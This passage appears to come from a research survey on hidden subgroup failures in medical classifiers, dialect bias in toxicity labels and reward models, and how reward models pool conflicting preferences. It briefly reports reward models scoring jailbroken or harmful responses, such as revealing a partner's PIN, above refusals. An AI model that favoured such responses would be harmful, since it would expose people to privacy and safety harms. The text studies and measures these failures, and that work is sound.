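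There was no real gain on skin lesions. The AUC on the difficult lesions, those that had needed a biopsy, was 0.875 before and 0.876 after. But in 70% of runs the clusters still separated out a group made up mostly of these lesions, whose lower AUC had been hidden by the overall AUC of 0.957. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had similar success with simple clustering of the pneumothorax images. In their results, 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster.

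In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied clustering to a network that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 clusters found by the method.

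The comparison makes clustering look somewhat better than it is, because the clustering algorithm received the network's own predictions. The worst cluster consists of images that the network almost always classified as positive, so it was bound to contain many false positives. Other clusters are harder to dismiss, including a poorly performing one in which pacemakers were common. Two clusters that both featured support devices such as tubes differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts detected, and nothing in the records explains the difference.

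Clustering can also miss a group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that networks learn during training to ignore nuisance variables, so small differences in how an image was taken may harm performance without forming a cluster.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, trained classifiers to treat image clusters fairly and compared them with classifiers trained on demographic labels. With the best fairness method they tried, using clusters narrowed the average gap in AUC between demographic groups from 0.082 to 0.067, but with another method it widened the gap from 0.095 to 0.106. They also prove that no demographic group's loss can exceed that of the worst cluster, provided each group is made up of whole clusters. Their own data don't meet that condition (one skin-lesion cluster, for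 example, was 49% male and 51% female), so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement seen with some methods.

### Noisy labels and model selection

High loss can have more than one cause. The 50 hard images with drains in the worked example might be mislabelled, in which case training harder on them would teach the classifier mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that noise substantially loosens their bound, and that an adversary could plant bad examples that look like a minority group. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) observes that the worst-fraction loss is the same whether high losses are scattered over many inputs or concentrated on one kind that the model consistently gets wrong.

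Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, examined which examples end up in the worst fraction. On the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land were the hardest group but made up only 1% to 10% of that fraction, and its membership kept changing during training. Their alternative trains an ordinary model briefly, makes a single list of the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. The list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although 81% of the examples on it came from other groups.

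Neither method uses group labels in training, but both have settings to choose, such as α or the length of training. Liu and colleagues chose these settings once by accuracy on the worst group in a separate labelled sample and once by average accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the worst group under each choice.

| | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
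|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-fraction loss | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

An ordinary model whose settings were also chosen by worst-group performance reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Both methods scored below these figures when their settings were chosen without group labels. The labels also influenced the choice of α. The best value on Waterbirds was 0.2, but the hardest group made up only about 1% of the data, so the theoretical guarantee did not apply to it.

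Later work still depends on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used them to select the final model for every method it compared, including those designed to work without them. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) found that a method's guesses about group membership can be quite inaccurate as long as the worst group's loss in a validation sample guides training. GEORGE is an exception because it can select a model by its performance on the worst cluster. On Waterbirds, this gave an accuracy of 76.2%, whereas selection with true labels would have given 83.8%.

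An objective can fail the worst group even when group labels are used to choose its settings. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested an objective that mixes the average loss with a value close to the highest single loss. When its main setting was chosen by worst-group accuracy, the model had the best average accuracy in the comparison, 89.9%, but classified only 18.5% of the worst group correctly.

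The labelled sample can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small sample to learn to estimate attributes such as age and image quality from the image. Adding these estimates to five existing methods on three sets of medical images raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, by 1.2 to 18.4 percentage points. The exception was a method that retrains only a network's last layer, applied to chest X-rays. Without the estimates, it had the best worst-group accuracy of any method on those images, 77.7%, and adding them lowered this to 74.5%.

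A small sample takes little work to label, but someone has to decide which features to record. A hospital that labels its sample only by age and sex will not find out whether the classifier performs differently on patients with and without chest drains.

### When the group's labels are wrong

All of these methods measure loss against the recorded label. Random label errors tend to produce high losses because a model cannot predict them, but a model can learn systematic errors, so their losses can be low. For example, a network reproduced the knee grades well despite what they left out.

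A perfect forecast of the hypothetical hospital's spending has zero loss on every patient, including the worst tenth. Robust training and multicalibration therefore have nothing to correct, even though the 100 patients' illness scores are too low.

Robust training and multicalibration can do harm when the model is imperfect. The hospital's symptom-checklist model scores illness fairly but overestimates spending on the 100 patients, so its losses on them are unusually high. If the postcode is available, both methods will use it to lower the spending predictions for those patients, which will make their illness scores too low.

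Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions because the groups it protects may differ from those known to have suffered discrimination. Doubtful labels, such as arrests, are another reason not to use it in these areas.

The nearest real test comes from the MURA dataset, although subtle image features complicate it. A radiologist re-read a sample of the images and found that the original labels had marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. This second reading was needed to find the group, because clustering did not pick it out. These cases made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

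## Dialect in toxicity labels and reward models

Social media companies find abusive posts using classifiers trained on posts that people have labelled. These labels can be systematically wrong for a whole group, as hospital bills and arrests are. The best-studied case is African American English, which has its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), more than 30 million people speak it.

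### Tweets that annotators misread

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of 24,783 and one of 99,996, that paid online workers had labelled. Neither collection recorded dialect, so the researchers estimated it from the words in each tweet, using a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). That model had learned the vocabulary of each dialect from the locations of tweets and census figures on who lived there.

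The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it "offensive" in the smaller collection (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). Some of the words that led to these labels are not offensive when speakers of the dialect use them. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score below 10%.

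Classifiers trained on the two collections learned the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that the workers had labelled inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The true gap may be larger, because flagging a harmless tweet that the workers had wrongly labelled offensive counts as correct.

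By overall accuracy, the classifier did better on African American English, agreeing with the labels on 94.3% of those tweets and 87.5% of tweets in white-aligned English. The tweets were collected by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, and 77% of them are labeled "offensive". Because that label correlates with African American English, the share must be higher still for tweets in the dialect, so a classifier that flags nearly all of them will usually match the label.

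Sap and colleagues also ran this classifier on two other sets of tweets. In one, it gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. In the other, whose authors had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The researchers assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of each group's norms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites Davidson and colleagues, who found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter data sets.

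### Telling annotators the dialect

The workers had labelled the tweets without knowing who wrote them. To find out whether this mattered, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets from the two collections again, with five ratings per tweet from each group. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives the ratings of tweets in African American English. The averages count "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

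| | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 110 | 143 | 81 |
| Could it offend anyone? Yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could it offend anyone? No | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Average, offensive to anyone | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average, offensive to the worker | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race significantly changed how offensive they themselves found it.

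The instructions for the dialect and race groups also explained that certain words are harmless in African American English, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of being told how to take it into account. As the researchers point out, some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Checking their accuracy would require a second measure, such as ratings by people who speak the dialect, but about three-quarters of these workers were white.

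Hiring more Black annotators may not be enough. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up by Sap and other researchers, found that annotators' race did not affect their ratings of posts in African American English. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as racist. The paper therefore suggests including annotators who speak the dialect or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. A majority vote among the existing annotators would hide their disagreement.

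### Visible in the text, unmarked in the labels

A toxicity classifier receives information about dialect through a post's spelling, grammar and vocabulary, whereas the hospital's software had no field for race and a pulse oximeter has no sensor for pigment. But the classifier's training data have no label that marks the dialect or indicates that it should not raise the score. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports that its researchers knew of no data set with labels for both toxicity and African American English.

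Training rewards a classifier for matching the workers' labels. If dialect helps to predict those labels, the classifier will use it, just as the hypothetical hospital's model used the postcode. The hospital could delete the postcode, but dialect is spread across the whole text. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn, and the correlations between dialect and labels almost all remained. The exception was the label "hateful", whose correlation with the dialect fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing two forms of a reclaimed slur.

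Language models also represent dialect clearly. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) recorded the internal states of nine language models as they answered reasoning problems written in both dialects. A simple classifier identified a problem's dialect from those states with at least 99% accuracy.

I doubt that removing this information would be the right goal even if it were possible.

Whether "his ass" is an insult depends on the dialect, so a good classifier has to use the dialect to work out what a post means. It should then give the same score to posts that mean the same thing. A classifier cannot learn this from labels by workers who misread the dialect. Its developer needs labels from people who understand the dialect, or pairs of texts that differ in dialect but not in meaning.

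### Reward models and translated text

A reward model learns from people's choices between responses, so it could acquire the same bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for this bias, with sizes from about 2 to 20 billion parameters. The study started from RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, and removed the examples containing code, which left 1,843.

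The researchers translated the prompts and both responses into African American English. They first applied ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is", and then ten spelling rules that imitated pronunciation. They assumed that the better response remained better after translation.

A reward model is accurate on an example if it gives the better response the higher score. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated texts, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model scored a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the response "1234" higher after translation.

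That example suggests one way in which translation can lower accuracy. Suppose the better response originally scores g points more than the worse one, and translation lowers their scores by p and q points respectively. The new difference is

g − (p − q).

If p and q are equal, the penalty doesn't change the ranking, however large it is. But "1234" contains no words to translate, so translation changed only the refusal. Some of the lost accuracy may come from translation altering one response more than the other, rather than from difficulty understanding the dialect.

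Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the original and translated texts directly. All 17 models gave mainstream English higher scores on average, with standardised differences (Cohen's d) of 0.44 to 1.03. By the usual convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The result did not hold for 2,365 pairs of texts in which people wrote both versions. Most of the texts were tweets, and the models scored them without a prompt. Six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to African American English, and two showed no significant difference.

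To study the effect on conversations, the researchers kept the translated prompt fixed and varied the dialect of the response. Every model scored the response in mainstream English 0.34 to 0.85 higher than the one in the user's dialect. The models also scored mainstream responses higher when the prompt was in mainstream English. A language model trained on such scores would presumably learn to reply in mainstream English however the user writes, although the researchers did not train one.

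This might not be a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable and less trustworthy than a mainstream one. The loss of accuracy is the more serious problem if it also occurs with naturally written text. People who don't want replies in their own dialect still want a model to prefer safe and correct answers when they write in it.

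### Preferences that change with the topic

Yang tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems from a benchmark for which speakers of African American English had rewritten the questions. Yang gave each model both versions of a problem, each paired with the same correct answer, and subtracted the score for the African American English version from the score for the mainstream one.

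| Topic | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

On average, the models favoured mainstream English for algorithms and African American English for logic and planning. These effects were small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25. Across all topics, five models favoured mainstream English, three favoured African American English and two had no significant preference.

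Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than those that occurred only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This looks like the opposite of the penalty in *Rejected Dialects*, but the gap may have more to do with the kinds of words in each list than with dialect, since "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question.

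The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the reasoning test changed only the question, whereas Mire and colleagues changed the response. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and under the Bradley–Terry model these comparisons identify only the differences between the responses' scores. The training data therefore do not determine how scores compare across prompts, including two versions of the same question. A reward model could score every response to a question in African American English half a point lower without changing how it ranks them. The lower scores would matter if a developer selected training examples with a fixed score cutoff, but they would not by themselves train a language model to answer differently.

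The topic effects are compatible with the preference for mainstream responses in the conversation test, which kept the prompt fixed. Their averages across the ten models are hard to interpret because the models use different scoring scales, and models with more widely spread scores affect the average more.

Most of the remaining disagreement could come from the texts. Only when the dialect text was generated by rules did all the models prefer mainstream English. When people had written the dialect text, both studies found that preferences varied between models. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the source of the text may not fully explain the disagreement. Testing the same models on prompts and responses written by dialect speakers would help to settle this, and Mire and colleagues call for such a data set.

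### Is the translated dialect natural?

One translated response reads, "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." Probably nobody would write this. Reviewers of the spelling rules gave the resulting texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

The grammar rules did better. *VALUE* (2022), which introduced them, collected judgements from three workers on each of 2,556 pairs of sentences. At least two of the three workers accepted nearly all the changes, but all three agreed on more than 70% of the changes for only seven of the 11 types. These figures are for individual changes, and a text with many acceptable changes can still look odd as a whole. *Multi-VALUE* (2022), which extends the approach to other dialects and supplied some of Yang's word lists, had only one annotator for urban African American English.

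The dialect estimator that Sap and colleagues used also detected little African American English in the translated responses. It gave them an average probability of 0.10, up from 0.06 before translation, while the human-written dialect texts scored 0.39. But the mainstream versions of those human-written texts scored 0.19, so the estimator evidently responds to subject and tone as well as dialect.

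Unnatural text could exaggerate the bias, if reward models simply penalise strange spelling, or understate it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that synthetic dialect underestimates real effects, and its own tests used real tweets. A mainstream continuation was more predictable than the original for all six language models tested, even when the tweet had begun in African American English.

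Comparing dialect with misspelled mainstream text would help to separate the two explanations. Yang made this comparison for language models. The human-written dialect lowered their accuracy on the reasoning problems by 3.09 percentage points, whereas random character changes and translations into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Unfamiliar spelling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss for language models, but reward models need the same test.

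Having a language model write the dialect also only partly solves the problem. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers rated a model's conversions into the dialect 7.97 out of 10 for realism. However, *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) found that Black Americans saw more features of the dialect in model-written tweets than in the originals, which on average they did not consider to be in the dialect. Conversions may therefore seem realistic partly because they exaggerate the dialect's features.

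### Dialect as a marker of race

Many African Americans never use the dialect or use it only in some situations, and some people who are not African American use it too. Among the Twitter users who reported their race, the correlation between estimated dialect and being African American was only 0.21. The estimator's creators checked it against 31 spellings known to reflect the dialect's pronunciation, and it linked 30 of them to African American English. This result is good evidence that the estimator recognises the dialect's vocabulary, but not that it can identify a person's race.

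Studies of dialect cannot measure how Black users fare in general. The classifier's average probability of offence was about twice as high for tweets in African American English as for tweets in white-aligned English, but only 1.5 times as high for tweets by African American authors as for tweets by white authors. Black authors who write in mainstream English probably avoid much of this disparity.

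Dialect is more relevant than race to toxicity labels because the annotators misread the language. Telling them the dialect also requires less guesswork than telling them the author's race, and both lowered their ratings of whether a text could offend anyone by the same amount.

### Correcting a trained model

Once someone has labeled texts by dialect, developers can also use the labels to adjust a trained model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a method that uses 7,000 pairs of texts, each with an African American English version and a mainstream version. The method computes the average difference between the model's internal states for the two versions, then adds a multiple of that difference to the internal states as the model runs.

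With the adjustment, the six language models chose a matching continuation for text in African American English in 50% to 66% of cases, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. Further training on examples of matching text raised the share by 6 to 12 points. Three native speakers, who did not know which version was which, judged the adjusted continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of 200 cases and the original in 10%.

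The method needs paired texts, which ordinary training data lack, and it has not fixed how the models read African American English. After the adjustment, each model's judgement of whether a post was positive, negative or neutral still changed with dialect in at least 14% of pairs. The method also makes models more likely to write in African American English, which some speakers do not want from a chatbot, so a developer would have to let users choose.

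## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Annotators who misread a dialect produce wrong labels. A reward model can also fail a group when every annotator correctly judges what suits them, because people want different things and the training data combines their choices.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This spares most users a small annoyance, but poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

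### The grant in numbers

Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when a response includes the grant information, and the other 20% gain 10 units. The average effect is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2,

so a company that wants the highest average utility should include it.

Now suppose each user compares a response that has the information with one that doesn't, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. A richer user picks the information with probability 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%, and a poorer user picks it almost every time. The information's share of the votes is

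0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 1.000 = 0.415.

A single reward model fitted to these votes gives the two responses a score difference of ln(0.415/0.585), or about −0.34. A language model trained on that score learns to leave the grant out.

Raising the poorer students' gain from 10 units to 1,000 would not help them, because they already vote for the information almost every time. The information gets most of the votes only when they make up more than about 32% of users, but it is better on average once they exceed 9%. Between those two figures, the reward model ranks the responses the wrong way round.

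The reward model reproduces the 41.5% exactly, so it would look perfect when tested on votes held back from training. But the pooled votes it is trained to predict are not a valid measure of average benefit.

### Hidden context

Income is the *hidden context* here, since it shapes users' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. The reward model gives each response a single score, r(a), so fitting it must combine the utilities for every value of z.

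The same mathematics covers kinds of hidden context other than who the annotator is. A developer may mix comparisons that annotators made under different instructions. Annotators may also have information that the model isn't given, such as the date, or they may make random mistakes.

### Pooled votes as a Borda count

The *Borda count* is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. It ranks an option by how often it beats the other options on average:

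B(a) = average over the other options b of P(a beats b),

where P is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses in exactly this order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, annotators who compare pairs picked uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

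The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the training loss is zero for every response, which gives

sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])) = sum over b of P(a beats b).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response a if it is compared once with every other response, and the right side is the number it actually wins on average. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any other response, so its predicted total is higher. The predicted and actual totals are equal, so its actual total is higher too.

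With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, and the grant loses. With three or more, it can overrule the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which annotators always pick the option they prefer. (The 10% who value B at 1 are among the 40% who value A at 0.)

| | Utility | Average utility | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 for 60% of annotators, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% |
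| Option B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| Option C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

In every pair, most annotators choose the option with the higher average utility. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But B beats C with 90%, which raises B's average vote share above A's, so the reward model scores B highest.

Annotators can exploit this. If slightly more than 10% of them, all supporters of A, falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop below 60% and A would come first. Social-choice theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of misreporting under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same weakness.

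Actual reward models only approximate the theorem because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, developers have a sparse sample of comparisons and the model has to generalise across prompts and responses. The Borda count is therefore a poor guide to any single score, but the theorem still implies that collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not bring the scores closer to average utility.

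### Middling answers and the choice of rivals

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how a response that few people want much can rank highest. In its example, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
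| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count. Against the long summary, for example, types B and C each choose the medium one 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split. Type A chooses the long one 95% of the time, 45 points above. Type A's preference is three times as strong as either of the others, but its margin over an even split is only about twice as large, so types B and C together slightly outweigh it.

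With these numbers, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of the votes against either rival, so its score would be barely higher than theirs and the effect on a language model would be tiny. The margin depends on how strongly people feel. If everyone's utilities were twice as large, the medium summary would win 59%.

The ranking also depends on which responses annotators see. Shirali and colleagues give another example, with two equally common types of user and three responses.

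| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 narrowly beats response 1, with 50.2% of the votes. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57% and response 2 only 52%, so response 1 scores better relative to response 2 the more often response 3 appears in the comparisons. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, response 2 ranks first. At 4%, response 1 ranks first, even with unlimited data, although people's preferences and the average utility of each response are unchanged.

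Shirali and colleagues found the same behaviour with real opinions. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-step scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated each political group's utilities from its answers. The Borda count put the third answer on the scale first, although every group ranked it second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in which answers were used for comparison also changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose this question from many and had to assume a model to estimate the utilities, so the result shows that the problem can arise with real opinions, but not how common it is.

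They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO produces the same Borda ordering, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

### When votes reveal the average and when they cannot

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda count sometimes ranks responses in the same order as average utility. The two rankings match, apart from some unusual distributions, when annotators' deviations from each response's average utility are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Simple random error in judging each response meets these conditions. The grant example does not, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about the alternative.

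In general, no method can recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons alone. The proof uses two populations in which everyone gives option A a utility of 0. In the first, half the people give option B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half give B a utility of 1 and half give it −3, for an average of −1. If people always vote for the option they prefer, B gets half the votes in both populations. Any algorithm must therefore produce the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

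Random choice does not remove the difficulty. The grant information gets 41.5% of the votes in a population where it does 1.2 units of good on average, and it would get the same share in one where it left everybody 0.34 units worse off.

A Borda count gives little extra weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that average utility is also open to criticism, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

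### Scores with a spread

If comparisons cannot reveal the average, they may at least reveal where people disagree. In *distributional preference learning*, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one number. The simplest version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. When an annotator prefers a to b, the training loss is

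−ln Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[s(a)² + s(b)²] ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a draw from a's distribution exceeds a draw from b's.

A response's spread shows up in its results against different rivals. If a response has a mean of 0 and both it and its rivals have a standard deviation of 0.5, it beats a rival with a mean of −1 in 92% of comparisons and one with a mean of +1 in 8%. If the response's standard deviation is 3 instead, the figures are 63% and 37%. Training therefore assigns a large spread to a response that loses surprisingly often to weak rivals and beats strong ones surprisingly often.

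The method also gives a summary figure for a whole data set:

r² = Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + average of s²].

The value r² is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses. The method attributes the rest, 1 − r², to hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained models on each half and on the whole set, and the combined model's input did not include which instruction the annotators had followed. They also tried a version that spreads probability over ten fixed utility values instead of using a normal distribution.

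| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since r² fell when the two objectives were combined. Each r² value is harder to interpret on its own, because the two versions give widely different values for the same data. Comparisons within a prompt also don't determine how scores compare across prompts, so if the calculation pools many prompts, part of r² may reflect arbitrary differences between them.

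The test also made the context harder to guess than it was in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness half of the original data were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a model could infer the instruction from the prompt. For the test, the language model GPT-3.5 relabelled a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. The fall to 0.53 shows that the method can detect strongly conflicting instructions, but it does not show that the original data contained that much hidden context.

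Later work has addressed two limits of the method. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons alone cannot fix the scale, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They prove that two rough quality labels per response are enough to fix it. Suppose 84% of people would rate a response above 0 and 50% would rate it above 1. If the ratings are normally distributed, their mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In the experiments, however, other reward models and language models supplied the labels, and these models may not disagree in the way people do.

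A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it poorly fits the grant example, where most users mildly dislike the information and a few badly need it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict distributions with several peaks, and it did so more often when human ratings were more divided.

### Optimising the low end

A developer can use the spread to make training cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues score a response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this is μ − 2.33s, so a larger spread lowers the score.

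They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe response with a jailbroken one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the jailbroken response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
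| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, scored by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed values, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten fixed values, scored by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A jailbroken response is always more harmful than the alternative and often more helpful, so the two sets of annotators disagree about it and its scores are widely spread. Using the low quantile penalises that disagreement. With ten fixed values, it nearly halved the standard model's rate of preferring jailbreaks and lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 percentage points. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

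The same caution would be bad for the students who need the grant. Including the information has a mean utility of +1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so a model that assumes a normal distribution would put the 0.01 quantile at −9.0. Even a model with the exact distribution would put it at −1, the loss to richer users. Leaving the information out has a utility of 0 for everyone, so the cautious score favours leaving it out. Scoring responses by a low quantile protects people from bad ones, but it also penalises a response that is very good for a few people and slightly annoying for the rest.

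This verdict depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the designers count leaving out the information as a loss of 10 for poorer students, instead of counting its inclusion as a gain of 10, and likewise count leaving it out as a gain of 1 for richer users. Everyone's preferences are the same as before, but the response without the information now has a 0.01 quantile of −10, while the response with it has a utility of 0 for everyone, so the cautious score now favors including it.

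Each person's choices determine only the differences between that person's utilities, so adding a constant to one group's utility for every option leaves the votes unchanged. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only ways of combining utilities that keep the same ranking after such changes. They see no good reason to weight people unequally, so the result is a serious argument for average utility as the target. The argument applies when comparisons are the only evidence about utilities, unless a developer can justify a common zero point, such as a basic standard of safety.

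### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out the worst case. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses response x over response y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)])).

A higher β means that people more reliably choose what they prefer. The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is highest. At a distortion of 2, users might get only half of the achievable average utility.

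The bounds all involve one quantity:

K = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K, however many users take part. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, so β is ln 99, or about 4.60, and K is 2.34.

K comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With this β, a person who slightly prefers one response moves the expected vote by 1.15 percentage points for each 0.01 of utility. A person with the strongest possible preference, one full unit of utility, moves it by 49 points, an average of 0.49 per 0.01. The ratio of the two rates is 2.34.

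The proof that no method can do better uses a population built around this difference. About 2.3% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. All comparisons then split evenly, so the votes don't identify the special response, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. With many responses to choose from, a method can do little better than guess.

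*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves this limit without fitting scores. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, like a strategy in a two-person game that no opponent can exploit. The guarantee holds regardless of which responses annotators compared and how closely the language model must stay to its starting point.

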